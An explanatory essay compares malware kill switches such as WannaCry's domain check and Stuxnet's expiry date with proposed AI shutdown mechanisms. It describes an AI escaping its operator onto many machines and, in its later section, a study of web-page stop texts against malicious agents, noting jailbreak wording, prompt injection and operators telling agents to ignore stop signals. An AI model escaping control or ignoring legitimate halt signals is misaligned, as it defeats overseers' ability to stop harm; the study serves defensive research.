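# Malware kill switches and self-limiting code compared with AI shutdown mechanisms

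## The parts of a software off-switch

A software off-switch is any mechanism for stopping a running program. Refineries and chemical plants use a physical counterpart, a safety system that halts the process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) begins with this example to explain what a "kill switch" for artificial intelligence would be. Several American politicians proposed requiring one in 2026.

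Malware writers built software off-switches before AI developers did. Some gave their programs a way to stop, such as a web address the program checked, an expiry date, or a command to delete itself. Others released code that nobody could recall. Malware is worth comparing with AI because it ran on large numbers of machines belonging to strangers. Once copies of a program run on hardware its maker doesn't control, unplugging one machine stops only the copy on that machine.

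### Worms, payloads and command servers

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program or file to spread. Worms are modular, according to *Computer worms*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, so an author can join the part that spreads to ransomware, spyware, or code that floods a website with traffic. IEEE adds that in favourable conditions one released copy can infect thousands of machines within minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to find and use a switch.

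The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the damage, not the part that spreads it. It might encrypt files for ransom, steal passwords or wipe a disk. Some worms carry almost no payload but still cause trouble through the network traffic they generate.

Much malware also needs instructions after it infects a machine. It gets them from a command server, often called a "C2" server, for command and control. The infected machines under one such server form a botnet. The server lets the attacker change plans after releasing the malware, but anyone who takes it over also gains the communication channel to every machine in the botnet.

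Defenders exploit that weakness with a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the traffic infected machines send to a malware address. Malware usually finds its command server by a domain name, which the Domain Name System translates into a numerical address. Antonakakis and Dagon, who study botnets, write that defenders usually change the system's entry for that name so that it leads to their own server, typically with help from the companies that register domain names. Shadowserver, an organisation that runs sinkholes, calls this server a "benign listener" in its training document *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022), and says it can interpret incoming connections to varying degrees.

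In December 2024, the German government seized command servers of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of cheap consumer devices. Shadowserver has since redirected the traffic of nearly 3 million of these devices, according to *HTTP Events* from Ireland's NCSC. The malware remains on the devices with nobody giving it orders, so Shadowserver sends reports to national response teams, who can track down the owners.

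### Weights and inference

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface or content filters.

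A model's weights are a file that does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips and runs inference. Anyone with a copy can do that, with or without the developer's permission. Most of the leading companies keep their best models' weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for anyone to download and run.

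An ordinary model spreads because people download it, move it to new servers or steal it, whereas a worm copies itself. Some proposals for AI shutdown account for the possibility of a model that copies itself onto other machines.

### Five questions

Most of the difference between one off-switch and another comes out in the answers to five questions:

1. What signal triggers it?
2. Who can send that signal?
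3. What happens if no signal arrives?
4. What exactly stops?
5. Can the program start again?

The signal may be a message over a network, a reply from a web address, a date on the machine's own clock, or a loss of power, but it has to reach the machine. In *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) warn that scans for infected machines miss some of them because people shut computers down, unplug them from networks and move them around. A stop message sent over the same network will miss those machines too. A date check doesn't need a network, but nobody can bring the date forward if something goes wrong early.

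Those who can send the shutdown signal range from one person holding a secret key to anyone who notices how the switch works. The sender need not be the program's author. Police who seize a command server, for example, can send any command the malware obeys. In AI, too, Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner" and point out that this may not be the developer or owner of the technology. A cloud company can cut power to chips running somebody else's model. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize current American proposals for leaving unclear who triggers the switch and what it shuts off.

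People most often skip the question of what a program should do when no signal arrives. A program that runs by default continues unless a stop signal reaches it, much as a train keeps moving until someone pulls the emergency brake. A program that stops by default halts unless its permission to run is renewed, much as a train with a dead man's pedal brakes when the driver's foot comes off. The simplest way to build the second kind is with an expiry date, where the author grants permission once, up to a fixed day, and never extends it.

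If a message is lost, a runs-by-default program keeps running, perhaps doing harm, while a stops-by-default program halts even though it may have been doing nothing wrong. Malware authors have little reason to make their programs depend on constant renewal, because defenders could then stop the malware by blocking the renewals. A company with paying customers dislikes this design for a different reason, which is that every network fault would become an outage. A hosted AI service normally runs by default, but it would stop by default if, for example, its chips needed a new authorisation every morning.

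Souppaya and Scarfone describe an infected machine that contacts another computer at intervals. If a defender disconnects the machine, the failed contact may trigger the malware's payload, which overwrites everything on the hard drive. Defenders can also use a missing response as a trigger. On some networks, when a computer fails to answer a security check, the equipment automatically moves it to a separate segment where it can't infect the others. This applies a stops-by-default rule to the machine's network access, and it works without any cooperation from the malware.

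An off-switch may stop the malware's spread, its payload, or both. Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of shutting down all network access, which might be very effective against spread but would leave the malware on each infected machine able to keep damaging files. A switch could also disable the payload while the worm keeps copying itself.

For a hosted AI service, the fourth question is mostly about scope. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI platforms offer, lists four steps under the heading of an off-switch: reducing how often users can send requests, suspending a particular customer, retiring one version of a model, and shutting down the whole platform. Suspending a customer turns the AI off only for that customer.

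Malware can come back even after a kill switch has worked. Restoring a backup made during an infection also restores the malware. Souppaya and Scarfone also mention removable media, such as an infected USB stick that someone plugs in years later. If nobody fixes the weakness that let a worm in, a cleaned machine can quickly be infected again. The switch may not stop these new infections. If the program checks it only at start-up, it may have no effect on a copy that has already passed the check. If it depends on an online server, it works only as long as someone keeps paying for the server.

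### Three things "stopped" can mean

News reports that a worm has been "stopped" can mean that it no longer spreads, that it is gone from infected machines, or that the damage it did has been repaired. These are separate results, just as isolating a smallpox patient protects other people without curing the patient, and a patient who recovers still has scars.

For a worm, isolation corresponds to *no new copies*, meaning the worm has stopped spreading, though it may still be active on machines it has already infected. Recovery corresponds to *existing copies halted*. Healing without scars would be *damage undone*, with files restored and machines working again.

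Incident responders similarly divide their work into containment, eradication and recovery. The fit isn't perfect, since Souppaya and Scarfone count both stopping the spread and preventing further damage as containment, but they stress that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. They also warn against declaring an incident over just because far fewer machines are infected, since the remaining ones can start it again.

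No off-switch achieves the third result by itself, because a stop signal can make a program quit but can't decrypt a file or rebuild a disk. Where an attacker has had administrator-level access, Souppaya and Scarfone recommend rebuilding the machine from scratch rather than only removing the malware, because nobody can be sure what else the attacker changed. So a switch can halt every copy within the hour and still leave victims with months of repairs. A switch's usefulness depends a good deal on how early in the damage somebody uses it.

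### What turning off an AI system can mean

"Turn it off" is similarly ambiguous for AI. It can mean withdrawing users' access, stopping inference, or reaching every copy of the weights.

Withdrawing access is the mildest measure. The model may still be running for the company's own staff or for customers whose accounts remain open. Unlike destroying a model, it can be reversed in as little as a day. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Tom's Hardware reports in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that Commerce imposed the controls on June 12 and lifted them on June 30, and that customers regained access on July 1.

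Stopping inference goes further, since no copy under the operator's control then produces output for anyone, though the weights stay where they are. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, treats these as separate capabilities. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and "shut down" the technology, a phrase the bill leaves undefined.

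The same bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Investigators could use them to find out what went wrong, and the company could restart the model, so a lawful shutdown would be reversible by design. Malware defenders would be happy to see every copy gone, whereas the people ordering an AI shutdown may well want the system back soon, after a repair.

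In the most demanding sense, shutting down a model means stopping every copy of its weights. This is at least conceivable for a model that has never left its developer's servers, because the developer knows, or ought to know, where the copies are. An open-weight model has no recall path, meaning no way for anyone to reach released copies and stop them. Even if the developer stops hosting the model, people who downloaded it can keep using it. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that once the public can download the weights, nobody can roll back all existing copies or ensure that they all receive a safety update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily.

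An AI system that escaped its operator would pose the same problem, even though nobody had chosen to publish it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes finding the hardware the first task, because nobody can shut off a machine they haven't located. In the optimistic case, the AI has reached only a few data centres, and the authorities find them and switch them off. In the pessimistic case, many copies run on consumer machines or across a botnet, and stopping them becomes more like stopping a worm. Whether current models could get that far is a separate question, but an off-switch at the original company would not stop copies running elsewhere.

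The damage may also outlast the program. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish society's capacity to interrupt an AI system from its capacity to recover afterwards, and they list human dependence among the reasons a simple off-switch may not suffice. If a hospital or a power grid relies on a model, switching the model off also causes harm. The House bill partly allows for this by asking regulators to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving an operation to a backup or to an earlier version of the model.

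### Four cases

The five questions have different answers for WannaCry, Stuxnet, removal commands and NotPetya. WannaCry, a ransomware worm of May 2017, first tried to reach an unregistered web address and quit if it got an answer, so anyone who registered the address could send the stop signal. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, had an expiry date after which it would stop spreading without any outside signal. Removal commands make malware disable or delete itself. Whoever controls the command channel, criminal or police, can use them on every copy that still connects to it. NotPetya, a destructive worm of June 2017, had no recall mechanism, so even its creators could not have stopped the copies they had released.

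## WannaCry: a stop signal that anyone could send

WannaCry struck on Friday, May 12, 2017. It encrypted the files on Windows computers, demanded about $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them, and tried to spread to other computers. According to *WannaCry Ransomware Campaign Exploiting SMB Vulnerability* (2017), an advisory from CERT-EU, the cyber incident team for the EU's institutions, the worm affected more than 200,000 machines, including some at Telefónica in Spain and in hospitals of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It got in through EternalBlue, a method of attacking Windows' file-sharing system that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

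### The check, step by step

The code that stopped WannaCry is only a few lines long. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), an end-of-year review by the security company that found the switch, reproduces it. On each newly infected machine, the worm went through these steps:

1. It asked Windows to open a web address, a long string of gibberish ending in ".com" that nobody had registered.
2. If a server answered, the worm closed the connection and exited. At that point it hadn't encrypted anything or tried to infect another machine.
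3. If the connection failed, the worm installed itself as a Windows service, meaning a program that starts with the computer. It then scanned for other vulnerable machines and unpacked the ransomware.
4. Whenever the computer restarted, the service ran the check again.

Any reply from the server stopped WannaCry. Stevens (2017) confirmed in *Quickpost*, a blog post with follow-up comments, that even an "access denied" error worked. The stop signal carried no password or signature, so the worm had no way to distinguish its author's server from anyone else's. It attacked if it received no reply, so it ran by default, unlike a laboratory worm that needed a permit before it would start.

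### Registering the address

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old researcher at Kryptos Logic, described the day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on his blog, MalwareTech. He came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. to reports of NHS systems failing across the country. He got a copy of the malware from a fellow researcher and ran it on a test machine, where it tried to reach an unregistered address. He registered the address at once for $10.69, a price he recalled years later in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*.

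Registering the address was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand like it in the previous year. He would normally point the address at a sinkhole to measure the outbreak, then study the code for a way to disable the malware. This time the first step disabled the malware, though he didn't know it yet.

The first hint came within seconds, when an analyst at another security firm who had asked for the sample couldn't get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to find out why, because the traffic was pushing his servers towards their limit. At about 6:23 p.m. he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other addresses later. Five minutes after that, the colleague told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Hutchins then saw a tweet from Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, reporting the opposite. To settle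 it, he ran the worm again, and nothing happened. He then changed a setting so that the connection would fail and ran it once more. This time it encrypted his test machine, and he jumped around with excitement.

A month later, Hutchins's chief executive gave a slightly tidier version to the US House of Representatives in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (Neino, 2017). He said the team had spotted what looked like an anti-detection mechanism and then registered the address. Hutchins's account is probably closer to what happened, because he wrote it the day after the event and left in the embarrassing parts. Neino puts the discovery at about 10 a.m. Eastern time, which is 3 p.m. in Britain and 2 p.m. UTC. Records of requests for the address show the worm starting at around 8 a.m. UTC, so it spread freely for about six hours. The team took more than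 three hours to learn that it had stopped the worm.

Grooten (2017) points out in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* that researchers commonly register unclaimed addresses they find in malware, and that Hutchins was only the first to register this one. It was luck that he sent the stop signal, but someone else would have sent it if he hadn't.

### A sandbox test or an off-switch?

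Hutchins thinks this check was a badly designed test for sandboxes, the sealed environments where analysts run suspicious programs. Some sandboxes answer every web request, including requests for addresses that don't exist. If a program gets an answer from an address nobody has registered, it is probably in a sandbox, and it can quit before the analysts see what it does. Hutchins cites the earlier malware Necurs, which looks up five random addresses and exits if they all lead to the same place. WannaCry used a single fixed address, so once that address was live, copies all over the world quit as if they were in a sandbox.

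The other explanation is that the attackers wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Analysts at the security firm NVISO (2017) thought the address was most likely a built-in kill switch that the attackers never used, since they hadn't registered it.

Grooten finds neither explanation satisfactory, because everyone in the trade knows that researchers will quickly register an address like this, and better methods existed for both purposes. His objection seems to weaken the off-switch theory more. A sandbox test is useful even if it only delays analysts for a few hours, but an off-switch that strangers will find first gives its author little control. WannaCry's creators also let the worm run for six hours without registering the address, though that isn't long enough to prove much. A clumsy sandbox test would also be consistent with the rest of the program, which was careless. SecurityWeek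 notes that the decryption didn't work, so victims couldn't get their files back even if they paid.

In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie also leans towards the sandbox explanation, which would make the best-known malware kill switch a bug. Mackenzie says that only the worm's creators could settle the matter, but they are unlikely to, since the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the worm to a North Korean hacking team.

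### How many infections it prevented

The main estimates come from Kryptos Logic, which ran the sinkhole and explained its method in *WannaCry* (2017), a post published two weeks after the outbreak. The worm contacted the sinkhole once each time it started, so each contact meant either a new infection or a restart of an infected computer. The analysts assumed one to three restarts a day and filtered out contacts from web browsers and people attacking the sinkhole. That left about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims. Many computers can share one internet address, and some addresses made tens of thousands of contacts a day. The company concluded that the switch had averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections.

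By mid-June, Neino was reporting more than 60 million blocked attempts, which he thought could have affected at least 10 to 15 million separate systems. By December, the company had counted about 900 million attempts, but it warned that this was not the number of machines protected, because restarts and reinfections added to the count.

None of these numbers measures how many people kept their files because of Hutchins. A computer can lose its files only once, however many times the worm reaches it, and without the switch, administrators would have patched faster or unplugged their machines. But a copy that exits also never infects other computers, and those prevented infections don't appear in any count. Even the damage before the switch is uncertain. Kryptos Logic estimated a few hundred thousand affected systems in its May post, while Neino told Congress it might have been one to two million.

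Individual cases are more convincing. Kryptos Logic describes an organisation with no sign of the worm for the first 72 hours. A single infection appeared on May 18, and within a week the organisation's network had contacted the address almost 150,000 times. Kryptos Logic guessed that at least 15,000 machines were infected. In June, Neino's team counted about 275,000 blocked attempts in two days at a hospital on the US east coast, and he thought the hospital probably still didn't know it was infected. In both places the worm was spreading between unpatched machines, but the check stopped each copy before it could encrypt anything.

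Kryptos Logic saw thousands of businesses that hadn't patched their computers, and suspected that they felt no urgency because the kill switch had protected them without any visible sign of trouble. The businesses remained vulnerable to any later worm that used the same weakness.

### Where the signal failed to arrive

The kill switch didn't recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2017) warned administrators that updated antivirus software wouldn't recover them either. CERT-EU pointed to a tool that sometimes could, by searching the computer's memory for the prime numbers used to make the encryption key. It worked only if the computer hadn't been restarted since the infection.

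A copy that had passed the check before Hutchins registered the address could also keep scanning for other computers to infect. It would stop scanning after 24 hours, or run the check again if the computer restarted sooner.

Administrators could also cut their own networks off from the signal. An IT department that finds malware contacting a strange address will normally block the address. Blocking WannaCry's address let the worm keep running, because a blocked connection had the same effect as an unregistered address. The NCSC had to tell administrators not to block it, and Kryptos Logic thought that some firewall operators or internet providers might have blocked it for a time.

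Large organisations often send all their web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that passes requests on. WannaCry tried only to connect directly. Stevens tested the worm on a network where the proxy was the only way out, and it infected the machine. When he altered the worm to use the proxy, it reached the address and exited. So an organisation with fairly careful network security could get less protection from the kill switch than a home user.

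Because WannaCry accepted an answer from any server, administrators could set up their own and direct requests for the kill-switch address to it, as the NCSC and CERT-EU both recommended. Anyone in charge of a network could therefore send the stop signal inside it, without internet access or help from Kryptos Logic.

Everyone else depended on the sinkhole staying online, and attackers soon tried to take it down. The first obvious attempt came from Mirai, a botnet that had earlier taken many popular websites offline by flooding part of the internet's address system with traffic. More floods followed, but Kryptos Logic kept its servers up, later with free help from Amazon and Cloudflare. If the sinkhole had gone down in the first 48 hours, the connections would have failed and new copies would have started attacking again. The same would happen if the registration lapsed. Two years later, Sophos'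 *The WannaCry hangover* still warned that the harmful versions could spread again if the original addresses became unregistered.

### Copies that ignored the signal

Hutchins warned on the first weekend that the attackers could remove the check and try again. New versions appeared almost immediately. On May 14, *WannaCry* by the researcher Matt Suiche (msuiche, 2017) reported one whose address differed by two letters. Suiche found the new address in under a minute and registered it, which stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading that version. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced another new address, which was already receiving one connection per second when the company registered it.

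It's odd that these versions kept a check at all, since removing it would have been as easy as changing the address. Kryptos Logic supposed that someone with basic skills had edited the original file, and that whoever released the copies must have meant researchers to find the new addresses. Suiche also described a version without a check that somebody had uploaded to a public malware database on May 14. It could spread, but it couldn't encrypt anything because the archive containing the ransomware was corrupt.

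According to SecurityWeek, this kind of version differed from the normal one by only two bytes. Botezatu, a researcher it quoted, believed that the same gang ran both because both demanded payment to the same Bitcoin wallets. But the wallet addresses would also have stayed the same if someone else had edited those bytes. Mackenzie's evidence suggests that someone else did, because the changes he studied looked like direct edits to the finished file, whereas the original authors could have changed their source code and rebuilt the program.

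In the last three months of 2018, according to Mackenzie's study, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts, involving 12,481 different files, to infect its customers' computers. The original WannaCry accounted for just 40 of those attempts, and edited copies accounted for the rest. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which together made up 97.8% of the detections, and all of them got past the check. In about half, the address was missing or altered, so it would never answer. The others had one of three small edits that made them ignore the result and carry on.

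All 2,725 files also had a corrupt ransomware archive. The most common file was the one uploaded on May 14, 2017. These copies had lost both the kill switch and the ability to encrypt, so they spread for years while hardly anyone noticed. They also gave some protection against the original, because WannaCry skipped machines that already had a copy.

The original hadn't died out, however. Jamie Hankins, who helped run the sinkhole, told an interviewer that it had prevented about 60 million "ransomware detonations" in June 2019 alone. This is compatible with Sophos's 40 sightings, because an original copy that reaches the address exits before it attacks anyone and so never appears in a record of attacks. But the 60 million may be too high, because some edited copies appear to contact the address and then ignore the response. From the sinkhole, these would look like copies that had stopped.

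### Text that tells an AI agent to stop

An AI agent that browses the web is also open to signals from strangers. It reads each page to decide what to do next, so a website's owner can put an instruction to stop on the page, without access to the model or help from the company running it. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested how well this works. They released the study in November 2025 and have since updated it with newer models, though not the strongest available now.

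They gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's contact details or scanning a site for security holes. Each used one of ten jailbreak patterns, which are ways of wording a request so that a model's safety training doesn't lead it to refuse. The researchers then put one of four kinds of stop text on the second page the agent visited:

- a direct order to halt, written in the style of the hidden instructions that attackers plant on web pages;
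- a legal notice citing real computer-crime laws;
- a string of characters that an algorithm had tuned to produce refusals in a smaller model;
- AutoGuard, a passage in the page's code that human visitors don't see.

Lee and colleagues found the AutoGuard text by automated search. One model wrote candidates, other models acted as malicious agents, and a third type of model judged whether each candidate had stopped them. They kept 100 candidates that had worked at least once, then tested them against all ten jailbreak patterns and several models to find the one that worked most widely. The winning text is meant to make the agent judge its task illegitimate, whereas the direct order only tells it to obey. The final test used none of the models from the search.

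Some models refuse harmful requests without any help. With no stop text present, GPT-5.2 carried only 37.8% of the requests through to the end, while Gemma 4 carried through 99.5%. The main measure therefore leaves out agents that refused before they saw the text. It is the share of the remaining agents that halted as soon as they read it:

halt rate = share halting at the text ÷ (1 − share refusing beforehand)

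If 60 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 of the other 40 halt at the text, the halt rate is 75%.

Lee and colleagues also gave agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same texts, using only GPT-5.2. The table shows both sets of results.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents halted (average) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct order | 46.3% | 0.8% |
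| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Tuned string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Halt rates varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98% of agents in its best setting, which used a version of Grok 4.3 that could also process images. Averaged over all four texts, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and only 9% for Gemma 4. How often a stop text works depends on the model, whereas WannaCry's check always gave the same result for a given answer.

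The rates also apply only when the agent sees the text. Lee and colleagues distinguish *delivery*, whether the signal reaches the agent, from *compliance*, whether the agent stops after reading it. WannaCry's switch had problems with both, because proxies prevented delivery on some networks and the edited copies didn't comply. The AI experiment guarantees delivery and measures only compliance, so its figures are upper limits for real websites, where an agent may never open the right page or may drop part of it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't check how much harm an agent had done.

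Making an agent ignore the signal takes even less skill than editing WannaCry. In one version of the test, the agent's operator told it in advance to disregard any stop text on web pages. AutoGuard's average halt rate fell to 16.4%, and the direct order's fell to 7.7%. Anyone who deliberately uses an agent to do harm can add such an instruction, so these figures are more realistic for a determined attacker. The higher rates may apply to an attacker who hasn't heard of the method, much as Hutchins's registration worked against copies that nobody had yet edited.

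An "uncensored" version of the Qwen model, with its safety training removed, refused nothing on its own but still halted for AutoGuard 39% of the time and for the direct order 36% of the time. It almost never halted for the legal notice. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who remove safety training target only the model's responses to its user, not its responses to text on a page. The agent will then help with a crime when asked, but may still stop when a web page contains what looks like a message from a developer.

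### When the wrong person sends it

Nobody minded that a stranger could stop WannaCry, because no copy of it was doing anything useful. AI agents often do useful work, which a stop signal can also interrupt. The direct order and the legal notice stopped almost every harmless task, and AutoGuard stopped most of them. A company could use such text to keep customers' shopping agents from comparing its prices, and a vandal could plant it anywhere agents read. Lee and colleagues describe the effect of the direct order and legal notice as a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable.

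The site owner can limit the damage by placing the text only where misuse would be serious, such as on payment pages or bulk data export tools. This spares agents that are reading the news, but it also stops an honest agent paying a bill. A better text would halt an agent only if its task was harmful. AutoGuard does this to a small extent, and Lee and colleagues regard the rest as an open problem.

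Developers also have good reason to make their agents less responsive to such text. The stop signal exploits the same weakness as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page to make an agent leak data or spend its user's money. Teaching agents to ignore instructions from strangers may make them ignore a stranger's stop signal too. In principle, an agent could ignore every outside order except an order to halt, because stopping is usually safer than acting. But vandals could still stop it at will, and halting halfway through a bank transfer or a software update can also do harm.

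The usual remedy for forged messages is authentication, where a program accepts only messages that carry proof of who sent them. Lee and colleagues propose an authenticated channel through which websites could state rules that agents must follow. This could work for agents whose developers want them to behave, once somebody decides who may send the signal, but an operator who wants an agent to do harm can leave the channel out. Authentication would not have helped against WannaCry. If the worm had required a signature from its author, Hutchins could have used the domain he registered for $10.69 to count the victims but not to stop the worm.

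## Stuxnet: an expiry date fixed in advance

Stuxnet's creators couldn't count on reaching the worm after they released it. They were targeting the Windows computers that engineers used to program industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium plant, and engineers usually keep such computers off the internet. A reply from a web server, like the one that stopped WannaCry, would seldom have got through. The security company Symantec concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the attackers had therefore built everything the sabotage needed into the program itself. The attackers also gave the worm an expiry date, June 24, 2012, which each copy could check against its computer's clock.

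### How the worm checked the date

The date travelled with each copy in a block of settings, as an eight-byte number that Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* decodes. When Stuxnet reached a new computer, its installer went through these steps:

1. It looked for the number 19790509 in the registry, where Windows stores its settings. If the number was there, the installer exited.
2. It compared the computer's clock with the stored date. If the date had passed, it exited.
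3. It wrote encrypted copies of its files to the disk, then checked the date again.
4. If the date still lay ahead, it installed drivers that would load Stuxnet whenever the computer started, and the worm began to spread.

Symantec thought the number in the registry might be a "do not infect" marker. Anyone could have kept Stuxnet off a computer by adding that number to its registry, even with no connection to the worm's creators.

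An installed copy checked the date again when somebody plugged in a USB stick, the worm's main way of reaching computers that weren't on a network. It copied itself to the stick only if the expiry date hadn't passed, the computer had been infected for less than 21 days, and the stick had five megabytes of free space and at least three files. Once a stick had infected three computers, the worm deleted its own files from it.

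Some of the worm's other ways of spreading had separate expiry dates. It stopped using a flaw in Windows' printing software on June 1, 2011, but it could use another Windows flaw until January 2030. An old copy could still attack other computers over a network after June 2012, but the new copy would have had to run the installer, which would have checked the date and exited.

The expiry date stopped Stuxnet from making new copies but did not halt the ones already installed. SecurityWeek (2012) wrote that Stuxnet "died" on June 24, but Symantec's Liam O Murchu was more careful, explaining in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that the code would still run, check the date and then not copy itself to USB sticks.

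Some Stuxnet infections lasted for years. The researcher Peter Kleissner took over two of Stuxnet's command servers and found at least 153 infected machines still contacting them in 2013 and 2014, according to The Register's *Super Stuxnet's SCADA slaves* (2015). Six were connected with industrial control systems. Kleissner warned that anyone who controlled the servers could use the remaining infections to cause considerable damage. The expiry date didn't remove this risk, because it didn't close the channel through which Stuxnet accepted new code.

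### An earlier version with two dates

Stuxnet's creators had earlier set separate end dates for its server contact and its spread. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes this older version, which was in circulation by November 2007. It stopped contacting its command servers after January 11, 2009, and stopped infecting computers on July 4, 2009. For almost six months in between, it could spread but couldn't fetch updates from those servers. Copies on the same network could also pass updates to each other, so someone who brought in a newer copy on a USB stick might still have updated them.

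The creators compiled the next known version on June 22, 2009, 12 days before the old one expired. It infected its first target about 12 hours after they compiled it. The timing suggests that they used expiry dates to retire old versions. Securelist likewise interprets the 2012 date as a sign that the attackers expected to have replaced the worm by then.

This would also explain why so few other malware authors use expiry dates. O Murchu called the feature "very unusual" in finished malware, though authors sometimes put it in test versions to keep those from spreading and attracting attention. An ordinary criminal gains nothing when an infection stops spreading, but a government that wants to sabotage one plant has more reason to care about infections elsewhere, since each gives someone another chance to find the worm.

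### How far it spread before the date

The security firm VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet publicly on June 17, 2010, 738 days before the expiry date. By September 29, Symantec had used traffic to Stuxnet's command servers to count about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran. The true number was probably higher, because the count left out infected computers that couldn't reach the servers, which were the kind Stuxnet was designed for. New infections in Iran also stopped appearing in the data on August 22, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections.

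Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace the spread backwards. The analysts used 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections across 1,800 network domains to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec thinks the worm spread beyond those organisations through their partners.

The limit of three computers per stick did little to prevent this. It didn't apply to spread over local networks, and each of the three computers could infect new sticks. In one attack in May 2010, somebody plugged the same infected stick into three computers at the target organisation, which used up the stick's allowance before the worm had gone anywhere else. Symantec's reconstruction shows long chains in which each computer infected only one other, but the analysts thought this pattern was due more to the small number of recovered samples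 than to the limit on copying.

The expiry date limited how long Stuxnet could spread, but not how far it could spread in that time. A much earlier date would have contained it better, but might have stopped the worm before it reached the plant. Infecting a first computer took up to 28 days after the program was compiled, and somebody then had to carry the worm to a machine with no network connection. The attackers may have been content with the result anyway, since Symantec believed they had probably completed their initial attack by the time anyone discovered the worm.

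It's hard to know how many infections the date prevented after June 2012. In August 2010 Microsoft fixed the flaw that let Stuxnet run from a USB stick, and a month later it fixed the printing flaw, so the worm was probably already in decline. But old worms can survive for years on unpatched computers, as WannaCry did, and Symantec expected Stuxnet to do the same. Most of the spread was over by the time the date arrived, but it probably prevented a low rate of infection that would have continued for years.

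### When the clock is wrong

An expiry date depends on the computer's clock, which the owner can change. Setting the clock back can allow an expired copy to install, and setting it forward can block one that hasn't expired. Most people do neither, but many computers have the wrong date anyway.

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, followed a monthly schedule based on each infected computer's clock. It spread from the 1st to the 19th, flooded a White House web address with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant until the next month. Moore, Shannon and claffy worked out this schedule from the worm's code and traffic in *Code-Red*.

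An improved version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on July 19, so it had only 14 hours to spread before midnight. Moore and Shannon (2001) reported in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that it infected more than 359,000 computers in that time. The cut-off prevented some further infections, but growth had already slowed because the worm was running out of vulnerable servers.

The cut-off worked on most machines, but those with wrong clocks kept spreading Code Red until its schedule let it spread everywhere again. CERT/CC (2001), the American centre that coordinates responses to security incidents, had received reports of such clocks and predicted that the worm would start again on August 1. It did, and by the end of that day Moore and colleagues had seen about 275,000 internet addresses spreading it. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same security hole, had a permanent shutdown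 date of October 1, 2001, and died out on schedule, while Code Red kept coming back each month.

### Duqu's renewable time limit

Duqu, a spying program discovered in October 2011, shared much of Stuxnet's code but used a different kind of time limit. By default, it removed itself from each computer after running for 30 days, according to Chien, OMurchu and Falliere in *W32.Duqu*. An earlier Symantec report, also titled *W32.Duqu*, put the limit at 36 days. The attackers could extend the limit for a copy by sending it additional components.

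If the attackers lost their command servers, nobody could send the extensions, and the remaining copies would delete themselves. This makes Duqu one of the few malicious programs that stopped by default. Defenders could have exploited this by cutting off the servers, but it also helped the spies by removing abandoned copies that investigators could use as evidence. Chien and colleagues thought the self-removal was meant to prevent discovery. Flame's operators instead sent a removal command after that related spying program was exposed.

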